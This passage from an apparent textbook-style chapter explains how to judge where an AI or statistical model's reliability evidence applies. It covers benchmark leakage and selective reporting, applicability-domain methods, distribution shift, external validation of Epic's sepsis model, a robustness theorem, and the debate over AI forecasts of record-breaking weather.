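A developer can also fit a system to a test without training on it. Suppose a firm tries twenty versions of a model on the same 100 cases. Each version has a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The best of the twenty will probably score about 95%, and the firm will choose that one. A drop in score on new or slightly altered cases is a sign of this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek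 V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks could be harder, which would explain part of each drop, so it would help to compare these drops with those of a model that nobody had tuned to the original tasks.

Signs of selective reporting include a missing year, a missing group, or a measure that changes from one release to the next. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a firm runs ten such tests and publishes only the best, the chance that the published test shows no failures rises to about 40%. Using a proper score doesn't stop a firm from leaving out bad results. Gaps in reporting are common, though, and can have innocent causes. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, a review of tools that screen for developmental problems, found only one that explicitly reported stable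 accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity.

Keeping a test private until the models have been scored makes leaks less likely. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this and compared models whose training data ended at different dates, since a leak should help only the later ones. The officer can do better by scoring the model on nights after the firm has frozen it, because it can't have been trained on river levels from those nights. She should decide beforehand which nights count and record all of them.

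## Finding the range of cases the evidence covers

Suppose the flood officer has results for 400 nights of heavy rain, and the model's output was good enough on 392 of them, or 98%. Tonight the weather service forecasts heavy rain on melting snow. Only 12 of the 400 nights had snow on the ground, so she has to decide whether the 98% applies to tonight.

### Reliable over which cases?

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, raises the same problem for reliabilists, who have to say which cases count towards a process's reliability. He imagines a user who can't see a picture and learns from an AI system that there is a dog in it. The designer reports that the system was right on more than 90% of the test pictures.

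If we instead count every input the system could receive, almost any image classifier is unreliable. Many possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, but most classifiers will still assign them a label. Altering a few pixels can make a classifier label a yellow bus as an ostrich. Classifiers can also mislabel realistic pictures. Buijsman cites a test by Alcorn and colleagues, who rotated vehicles into unusual positions. The classifier labelled all the usual views correctly but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and it confidently labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

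Yet similar classifiers do fairly well in self-driving cars on highways, and it would be strange if nobody could ever be justified in believing their outputs. Buijsman concludes that reliabilists have to measure reliability over a smaller range of cases.

Buijsman argues that most accounts of how to sort beliefs into processes don't let us describe the process more finely, for instance as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles", so that we can keep counting every case. These accounts go by the user's evidence, by how people would naturally describe what she is doing, or by the steps her mind goes through. A user who sees only the output has the same evidence and goes through the same steps whether the scooter is upright or not.

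Beebe's account allows finer descriptions because it splits a process wherever some factor changes how often the process is right, but the splitting never stops. Suppose someone multiplies whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer for 2 × 2 and almost nothing else. Beebe's rule eventually separates "multiplying 2 by 2 by adding", which is always right, from the other cases. Every true belief then comes from a reliable process and every false one from an unreliable process, so calling a process reliable adds nothing to calling the belief true.

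Choosing a range could go wrong in the same way, so Buijsman wants a rule that doesn't depend on where the system does well. He restricts the range by content and by input. The content restriction keeps only cases where the output was, or should have been, similar to the one being judged. This matters because classifiers are good at recognising hammers and teapots but bad at recognising screens and printers. The input restriction keeps only cases that differ from the actual input in small and plausible ways. A face in a photo could plausibly have a different nose, but not a third eye. One system that classified faces by gender was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group it did worst on. On Buijsman's view, a user could be justified in believing its output about one face but not another.

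Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental. In an example he takes from Henderson and Horgan, Fortuna has seen only one barn, which was yellow. She now assumes every yellow building is a barn, and she happens to be in a district where that is true. A model's success on cases like its training cases isn't luck of this kind, though Buijsman leaves a full account of the difference for later work.

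Part of the content restriction seems wrong for someone who already has an output. Suppose a classifier outputs "hammer" for 50 of 100 pictures of hammers and never for anything else. Its "hammer" outputs are always right, but Buijsman's range also includes the 50 hammers it missed, so the classifier scores 50%. Those misses matter to someone choosing a classifier, but they are no reason to doubt a "hammer" output.

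The officer's snowy night is a harder test of the proposal. Say that the model gave outputs similar to tonight's on all 400 nights, so that only the input restriction is in question:

| Range | Nights | Output good enough |
|---|---|---|
| All heavy rain | 400 | 98% |
| Heavy rain in winter | 100 | 94% |
| Heavy rain on snow | 12 | 75% |

With the 95% threshold she used before the care home opened, she can rely on the output only if the widest of the three ranges is the right one. Buijsman says only that the range should be reasonably large without being too large, which doesn't settle which one to use. Knowledge of rivers helps more, because melting snow adds water to the rain and changes how the river responds, which is a reason to use the 12 nights. But 12 nights are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 43% to 95%. She should conclude that she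 has little evidence about nights like this and send someone to the upstream gauge.

### Methods for drawing the boundary

Chemists have worked on this problem for decades. They use statistical models to estimate properties such as toxicity from *descriptors*, numbers that describe a compound's structure. Under OECD guidance, a model for regulatory use must have a defined *applicability domain*, the range of compounds for which its predictions count as reliable. The methods for defining this domain work for any model that takes in a list of numbers.

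The simplest method is to record the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training data and flag any new case outside those limits. This method misses new combinations of values that are each within the limits. For example, a river model's training data may include nights with 80 millimetres of rain and nights with frozen ground, but no night with both. Developers can draw a tighter boundary around the training cases, but it may still enclose regions that contain none. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training cases that lie on a circle, where the boundary also encloses the empty middle.

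Measuring the distance from a new case to the nearest training case detects gaps in the training data. However, someone has to decide how to weigh different variables, such as how many millimetres of rain count as much as one degree of frost. A single outlier in the training data can also make any new case near it appear well covered.

*Leverage* measures distance from the centre of the training data instead, and takes account of how the data are spread. The prediction site Way2Drug calculates it as

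*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*

where *x* is the list of the new compound's descriptors and *X* is a table with one row for each training compound. The inverse in the middle adjusts for how much each descriptor varies and for how they vary together. A common warning value, which NovaMechanics' *Applicability Domain (APD) based on the extent of extrapolation* uses, is 3*k* ÷ *n*, for *k* descriptors and *n* training compounds. The average leverage of the training compounds is *k* ÷ *n*, so the warning applies to compounds with more than three times the average. Way2Drug by default sets the warning value at the 99th percentile of the training compounds' own leverages. Both are conventions, and neither marks a point where models are known to fail.

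A *density estimate* places a small hump over each training case and adds up the humps. Schultz and colleagues convert the total into a dissimilarity score:

*d* = 1 − (density at the new case) ÷ (highest density at any training case)

A score of 0 means the new case is where training cases are most crowded, and 1 means no training case is close enough to add to the density there. One stray training case has little effect because the density it adds is small compared with the peak.

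The model can also provide its own measure of uncertainty. Developers can train many versions and see how far apart their outputs are, or they can train one network to output a likely error along with each estimate. Karpov, Pikulin and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Data-Driven Approach to the Design of Complexing Agents for Trivalent Transuranium Elements*, for a model of how strongly molecules bind to metals, including rare radioactive ones. The rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the actual error was 0.70, where 1 would mean that ranking the predictions by uncertainty gave exactly the same order as ranking them by error. Measures like these can find difficult cases that look ordinary. But they depend on the model they are supposed to check, and a model can be confident when it is wrong, as the classifier was when it mistook a scooter for a parachute.

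These methods can disagree even in a tiny example, such as a river model with one descriptor, the wetness of the soil before a storm, and ten training nights. The soil was fairly dry on five of the nights, at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18%, and soaked on the other five, at 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50%. If we measure wetness from the average, 30%, a night's leverage is its squared distance from 30 divided by 2,640, the sum of the squared distances for the training nights. The warning value is 3 × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.3. The distance method allows up to 4 points from the nearest training night. For the density method, each hump extends 5 points either way, and we flag a night if *d* reaches 1.

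| Soil wetness tonight | Range limits | Distance to nearest night | Leverage | Density score *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Inside | 12 (outside) | 0 (inside) | 1 (outside) |
| 52% | Outside | 2 (inside) | 0.18 (inside) | 0.65 (inside) |
| 60% | Outside | 10 (outside) | 0.34 (outside) | 1 (outside) |

At 30%, leverage is at its minimum, although no training night was anything like this one. Leverage comes from the theory of fitting straight lines, and a fitted line is most certain at the centre of its data, even if there are no data there. If the river responded to soil wetness in a straight line, low leverage would be a good reason to accept this night. But soil can soak up rain until it is nearly full and then shed most of it, so the response may bend sharply somewhere between 18% and 42%, and these ten nights can't show where. The distance and density methods are therefore safer for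 this night. At 52%, the range limits flag a night that is probably harmless.

### How well density separates good predictions from bad

Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, with four types of model for each, 20 combinations in all. They counted a prediction as reliable if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. For each combination, they chose the cutoff for *d* that gave the highest F1, with reliable predictions as the positive class. F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations.

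This result is weaker than it sounds, because in seven of the 20 combinations the best cutoff passed practically every prediction. For example, 62% of one model's predictions about superconductors were reliable, and so were 62% of those that passed the check. F1 was still 0.77, because a check that passes everything never rejects a reliable prediction. Other combinations did much better. On diffusion data, 57% of one model's predictions were reliable overall, compared with 96% of those that passed, and the check passed 89% of the reliable ones.

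The score works better on groups of predictions than on single ones, because a model can be right by chance on an unfamiliar case or wrong by chance on a familiar one. When Schultz and colleagues grouped predictions by *d* and measured each group's typical error, a cutoff separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. They acknowledge that this result may be too favorable because they chose the cutoff using the same groups. Still, errors generally rose with *d*, which makes it useful for deciding where to focus checking.

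Doing better than guessing the mean is also a low standard. On the synthetic data, Schultz and colleagues cut the largest acceptable error for one model to a quarter of its original size, and 97% of the predictions that passed were still within it. When they cut it to a hundredth, only 19% were. A user therefore has to set the cutoff using her own error limit, which is 30 centimetres for the officer.

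Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a stricter cutoff in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*. Their cutoff of 0.97 wrongly passed only 0.64% of the cases in their data. Their model predicted work functions, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material's surface, with an average error of 0.12 electronvolts on materials it had never seen. The average error was 1.87 electronvolts on surfaces with more extreme work functions than any in its training data. The team used the cutoff to screen about 11 million surfaces and kept about 95% of them. They still checked about 1,500 of the most promising independently, by recalculating their work functions with quantum mechanics, and 436 turned out to be extreme.

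A developer can build the domain check into the model. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) did this for models of 33 materials properties, so the models label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

### Changes that input checks miss

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it now meets. There are three basic kinds, which often occur together:

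- Inputs: heavy storms become more common, but a given storm affects the river as before.
- Labels (the outcomes to be predicted): floods become more common, but the conditions on flood nights look the same as before.
- The relation between them: the same storm on the same soil now produces a different river level.

Input checks are designed to detect the first kind of shift. If the labels shift, these checks may show that the overall mix of cases has changed, but each individual case will look familiar.

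Range limits, distance, leverage and density can't detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Before a forest fire, 50 millimetres of rain on damp soil might raise the river by 1.0 metre, and afterwards by 1.6. The model receives the same values for rainfall and soil moisture both times, so all four checks give the same result. The model's own uncertainty doesn't change either, because the model computes it from the same inputs. Schultz and colleagues produced an extreme version of this failure by shuffling the outcomes so that they were unrelated to the inputs. The model did badly at practically every value of *d*, including the lowest.

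In one of Buijsman's examples, fraud-detection systems treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, and then many honest customers started gardening during the Covid-19 pandemic. To detect such a change, someone has to compare recent outputs with what happened, or know that something relevant has changed. The officer knows about the fire long before she has data from enough new storms to measure its effect.

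### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model's ranking score, the same measure used for the criminal-faces network, was between 0.76 and 0.83.

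Other researchers then tested the model on their own patients, which is known as *external validation*. The best-known test appeared in 2021. At the standard alert settings, the model found 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of its alerts were right (recounted in Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and got a ranking score of 0.65. Scores varied greatly between hospitals, from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

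Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score may partly have reflected what the doctors knew. If hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe antibiotics, the relation between these orders and sepsis also differs from hospital to hospital, and no input check would find that shift.

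Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version's ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

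The new version still can't be moved between hospitals without testing. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would catch fewer than 60% if it used Emory's threshold. The model did worst at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, whose patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis after admission.

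A shift in labels alone can change what an alert means. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for about 12% of other patients. With sepsis in 6.4% of the visits, about a quarter of its alerts were right. If both rates stayed the same at a hospital where only 1.8% of visits involved sepsis, the share would be

(0.018 × 0.60) ÷ (0.018 × 0.60 + 0.982 × 0.12) = 8%

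MetroHealth, in Cleveland, did have a rate of 1.8%. There, 20% of the model's alerts were right because it raised far fewer false alarms, which nobody could have predicted from Oregon's results.

Epic also limits the model's domain, warning that scores from a patient's first hour aren't dependable without a blood count. The study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. Epic was right to state the limit, but a hospital also needs to know how many of its patients fall outside it.

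An alert can affect the record that evaluators use to score it. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. People in the next valley should likewise test the river model on local data.

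### Why robustness can't hold everywhere

Even well inside the domain, an output may flip between two nearly identical cases. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) calls a system's behaviour on an input *robust* if the system also shows that behaviour on all relevantly similar inputs. He proves that anyone's ability to rule out such flips is limited.

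Suppose a system outputs "flood" for a forecast of 80 millimetres of rain and "no flood" for 20, and forecasts count as similar if they differ by at most 1 millimetre. If every "flood" output is robust, the system must also output "flood" at 79 millimetres. That output must be robust too, so the system must output "flood" at 78, and so on down to 20, where we supposed it outputs "no flood". Every "flood" output from such a system can therefore be robust only if the system always predicts a flood or never does.

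The general result doesn't need a chain of small steps. It uses four premises:

- Factivity: if a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- Robustness: whenever a system shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the system's not being easily tricked into it. (A system can be tricked into a behaviour if it doesn't show it on this input but does on a similar one.)

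Hornischer proves that these together make trustworthy behaviour trivial, meaning that if the system shows the behaviour on one of the inputs similar to a given input, it does so on all of them. So there can't be a boundary with "flood" on one side and "no flood" close by on the other.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the system could be tricked into "flood" on some input. By Moore-closure, not being tricked is a trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent on that input. By Countermodels, there must then be an input x on which it is robustly absent, so the system can be tricked on x and on every input similar to x. The system can be tricked into "flood" only where it doesn't output "flood", so it doesn't output "flood" on any of these inputs. But if it can be tricked on x, it must output "flood" on at least one of them. This is a contradiction, so the system can't be tricked into "flood" on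 any input. Together with Robustness, this rules out any boundary.

Which premise to reject depends partly on how we define robustness. If "similar" means within a fixed distance, all four premises hold, and trustworthy behaviour is trivial. This is harmless if the categories are far apart with no inputs between them, but rainfall has no such gap. We could instead require only that each input have some margin, however tiny. The Countermodels premise then fails, because the inputs on which a system can be tricked lie exactly on the boundary, and a boundary has no interior. Hornischer thinks this makes robustness too easy to achieve, since a typical neural network would count as robust however badly its developers had trained it. He finds it more promising to require the same output on most similar inputs, with closer ones counting for more. This version can also avoid triviality by giving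 up Countermodels, though he says it needs more work.

A user could also reject the Robustness premise. The officer doesn't need every "flood" output to be robust, as long as she knows which ones aren't. The system could output "unsure" for forecasts between 45 and 55 millimetres. The theorem still applies, because there is now a boundary between "flood" and "unsure". But a 1-millimetre error in the forecast can no longer change "flood" to "no flood", the change that could leave people in a flooded street.

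If a domain check has a cutoff of 0.97, a case with *d* = 0.969 passes and one with *d* = 0.971 fails, although the evidence for the two is practically the same. It makes more sense to increase checking as *d* rises than to trust every case below the cutoff.

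## A worked case: AI weather forecasts beyond the historical record

A temperature that breaks a local record is outside the range of all earlier data for that place. Researchers can therefore use record-breaking temperatures to test whether an AI system's fidelity holds outside the range it learned from. Studies published in 2026 had conflicting results.

### The April finding

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES solves equations for how the atmosphere moves. The AI models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a weather model.

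The team divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any 2020 value beyond these as a record, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A heatwave that covers many cells for several days counts as many records.

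Across all cases, every AI model except Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature, and all three beat it on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller root mean squared error at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Its advantage was largest at short lead times, and the results for 2018 looked the same.

The AI models generally forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas HRES can forecast more extreme values because it uses physical laws. They expected AI models that forecast a range of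 outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same data. In *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from his university, KIT, Zhang advises against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses.

### Averages and possible outcomes

The three AI models output a single number for each place and time, and developers usually train such models on squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will reach either 35 °C or 41 °C, with equal probability, depending on whether clouds arrive. A model that outputs *x* has an expected squared error of

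0.5 × (*x* − 35)² + 0.5 × (*x* − 41)² = (*x* − 38)² + 9

If 35 °C and 41 °C are equally likely, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average, 38 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, the best possible model by this measure forecasts a temperature below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. The model can still forecast temperatures above the record, and would output 44 °C if the two possible outcomes were 41 °C and 47 °C. HRES instead simulates one way the weather could develop, so its output would be near 35 °C or near 41 °C.

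*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing an average with a single simulation confuses the type of forecast with its quality. That is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help someone who uses their output directly. A forecaster who issues a warning only when the output passes 40 °C won't issue one at 38 °C, and half the time that will be the wrong decision. She has made the same kind of mistake as the flood officer who read a daily average as a peak.

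### Selecting days by how they turned out

Zhang and colleagues measured errors on days when a record had actually occurred. Selecting days this way penalises even a perfect average.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent and standard normal (average 0, standard deviation 1). The best forecast is the predictable part, because the unpredictable part averages zero. If we keep only the days when the outcome was 3, the two parts add up to 3 and have the same distribution, so each averages 1.5. The forecasts for those days therefore averaged 1.5, which is 1.5 too low, even though they were the best possible. On days when the outcome was 4, the forecasts averaged 2 and were 2 too low. The underestimate grows linearly with the size of the event, as it did for the AI models, even though nothing in this example caps the forecasts. If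 we instead keep the days when the *forecast* was 3, the outcomes average exactly 3.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) give a more general proof in *Beyond the record* that doesn't require normal distributions. They show that for a perfect average forecast based on fixed information, raising the threshold for keeping outcomes never reduces the underestimate. They add that real error curves needn't follow this rule exactly, because they combine many places and situations.

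Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can also favor exaggerated ones. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared a perfect forecast with one that added 2.5 to it every time. Over all cases, the perfect forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerated one 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

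Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

The selection effect also doesn't seem to explain why HRES underestimated records less than the AI models did. Suppose a forecaster runs one simulation, with the same predictable part as before but an independent unpredictable part. On days when the outcome was 3, her forecasts also average 1.5, but their mean squared error is 3.75, compared with 2.75 for the perfect average. So a single simulation should underestimate records just as much and have larger errors. Selection should also matter least at short lead times, when little of the weather is unpredictable, but HRES had its largest advantage there. Either HRES was better at forecasting records, or something else in the comparison favoured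 it.

### The same forecasts against different reference data

One possible explanation is the reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the estimate of the current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. This is common practice, because each system inherits the biases of the data it learned from or started from. They also used HRES-fc0 to score versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's live estimates, and HRES again performed better.

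Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. They took the records that occurred in ERA5, kept the forecasts fixed, and changed only the data they used to measure the errors. These are the root mean squared errors for forecasts two days ahead:

| Model | Heat records, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind records, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
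|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES went from last to first on heat records. It did the same on cold records and on temperature across all cases, so the change isn't limited to extremes. On wind, HRES was the most accurate against both references, which makes wind the most robust part of the April finding. Even on wind, the AI models came closer to ERA5 than HRES did in cases where both had forecast a record.

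The two references often differ on when records occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking heat cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, and only 317,268 were in both. They consider HRES-fc0 more reliable because it comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model, has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres rather than 31, and shows mountains in more detail. If they are right, the reversal on heat weakens the April finding less than it first appears to, because HRES did better when measured against the more reliable reference. But the AI models in the table were trained only on ERA5, so their errors against HRES-fc0 partly reflect differences between the two datasets.

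### Scoring the chance of a record

An *ensemble* is a set of slightly different forecasts for the same time. If 10 of 50 forecasts pass the record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of breaking it. Researchers can use the Brier score to compare that probability with whether a record occurs. They can score every day, including days without a record, so they don't have to select days by their outcome. To also judge how extreme the forecast is, both October papers use a *threshold-weighted* score, which adds up the Brier score over every temperature above the record.

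Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a place where the record is 40 °C and the forecast is a normal distribution with an average of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. This forecast gives about an 84% chance of breaking the record. Suppose the temperature reaches 43 °C. At each level between 40 °C and 43 °C, the score adds the square of the probability that the forecast gave to staying below that level, and above 43 °C it adds the square of the probability that it gave to going higher. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the score adds the squared probability of going higher at every level above 40 °C, so the false alarm is penalised too. A cooler forecast, with an average of 39 °C, makes a useful comparison:

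| Forecast average | Penalty if it reaches 43 °C | Penalty if it reaches 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 39 °C | 2.84 | 0.01 |

If we scored forecasts only on days when the record was broken, the hotter forecast would always score better. Over all days, it scores better only if 43 °C occurs on more than about 30% of them, assuming only two outcomes are possible. The score stays proper because the threshold is set from past data, not from the outcome.

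### The October replies

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022, at lead times from 12 to 120 hours. They compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, mainly using HRES-fc0 as the reference. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% lower (better) than that of the IFS, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. They also counted how often a record was hotter than every member of the ensemble:

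| Ensemble | Share of records above every member |
|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

During the July 2022 heatwave in London, for example, every IFS member was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

The share of missed records isn't enough to judge an ensemble by, because an ensemble can lower that share by forecasting too many records. The corrected IFS did this, and records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted. The ratio was about 0.95 for the two AI ensembles and 1.48 for the uncorrected IFS. The AI ensembles therefore missed few records without raising too many false alarms.

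Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) on forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They used ERA5 as their main reference. All four ensembles beat the IFS on temperature records at every lead time. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

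The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the ensembles beat the IFS by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the IFS on winds far beyond the record, and only ArchesWeatherGen still beat it.

The AI models' advantage grew as the heat went further beyond the record, whereas a cap should have made it disappear. Two days ahead, it reached 55–62% for temperatures at least two standard deviations past the record, with the standard deviation taken from the year-to-year variation in each month's maximum. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only 28 combinations of grid cell and time were that hot. The IFS also predicted such heat about eight times too often, so a model could score much better just by avoiding those false alarms. Even with the threshold set at the record itself,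 about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from days when no record occurred, though the other three ensembles also improved on days when one did. For extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 did improve on the events themselves, where its average penalty was about half the IFS's.

The results here also depended on the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the IFS beat both AI ensembles on the Brier score for records at 72 hours, though not at 84. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that with HRES-fc0 as the reference, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS on heat just past the record. WeatherNext 2, which had been trained further on HRES-fc0, still did better than the IFS on average temperature errors. An AI ensemble beats the IFS under each reference, but it isn't always the same one.

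Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both references also draw on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations, and the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were 7–19% better than the IFS's. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every AI member, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. An AI ensemble is therefore the better choice for forecasting record heat in a particular town, but its hottest forecast isn't a safe upper limit.

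### Whether Zhang and colleagues have answered

Zhang's team doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the October papers. In slides from May 2026, the team said that their study was about models that output a single number and that they were still evaluating probabilistic ones.

The closest thing to an answer is a workshop paper that Zhang wrote with three of his critics. Those critics had already rescored the original three AI models in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026). They converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, using the relation between its past outputs and the outcomes, and then applied a threshold-weighted score. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. This shows that GraphCast's outputs contain useful information about records,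 but not that a forecaster can extract it, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored. A forecaster would have to fit it to earlier years, and it then couldn't give any probability to a value above the highest in its data.

As Biegert and colleagues describe it, the joint paper compares HRES with AI models on records in 2022, using the same starting data for every model and the same data to score them. HRES did best when the team selected days on which records had occurred. When the team rescored the forecasts, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, and those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The paper attributes the changes in ranking mainly to poor calibration, and less to an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. Zhang has therefore helped to qualify the April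 finding, but the joint paper tests models that output single numbers and does not address the results for ensembles.

### What the case shows about domain

A forecast can fall outside a model's training data for one place and still be within the model's domain. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather in the training data from elsewhere, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere may not break any record. Training data with no 41 °C day in London still includes such days in many other places. A value outside a grid cell's training range is therefore a reason to check the forecast, but a poor reason to reject it. To test extrapolation more directly, Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the models.

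There is now good evidence that the AI ensembles' advantage over the IFS extends past local heat and cold records, but the evidence for wind is mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located tropical cyclones better than the IFS for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated the storms' strongest winds at short and medium lead times, and the IFS came closer. A coastal town could reasonably use the AI ensemble to judge where a storm will go and the IFS to judge how strong its winds will be, so Zhang's advice to run both kinds of model still seems right for storms.

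Both October papers base their main results on 2022. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026), from November, also uses that year. One year can contain hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases but only a few dozen major heatwaves, and neighbouring cells in the same heatwave are not independent. The year 2022 was also the third La Niña year in a row. La Niña cools the central and eastern Pacific near the equator, and few records fell near the equator that year. Results from one year can't show how the models would perform after an El Niño, or whether their advantage will last as the climate moves further from their training data. Regional results are especially uncertain, because one event can dominate them.

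Neither October paper tested forecasts of rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases. The flood officer's river model depends on a rain forecast, so good results for record heat give her little reason to rely on an AI ensemble when a storm could bring more rain than the town has ever recorded.

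## Adjusting trust to scale: resolution, task length and number of uses

Suppose an AI model forecasts a region's weather well up to ten days ahead, and a flood officer wants to know whether heavy rain will fall next week on the hills above her town. The hills are 40 kilometres across, and the model's map has a value roughly every 28 kilometres. The forecast may still be wrong for the hills, because a grid can be much finer than the detail a model gets right. Similarly, a system that is reliable on short tasks or over a few uses may not be reliable on long tasks or over many uses, so she has to test resolution, task length and number of uses separately.

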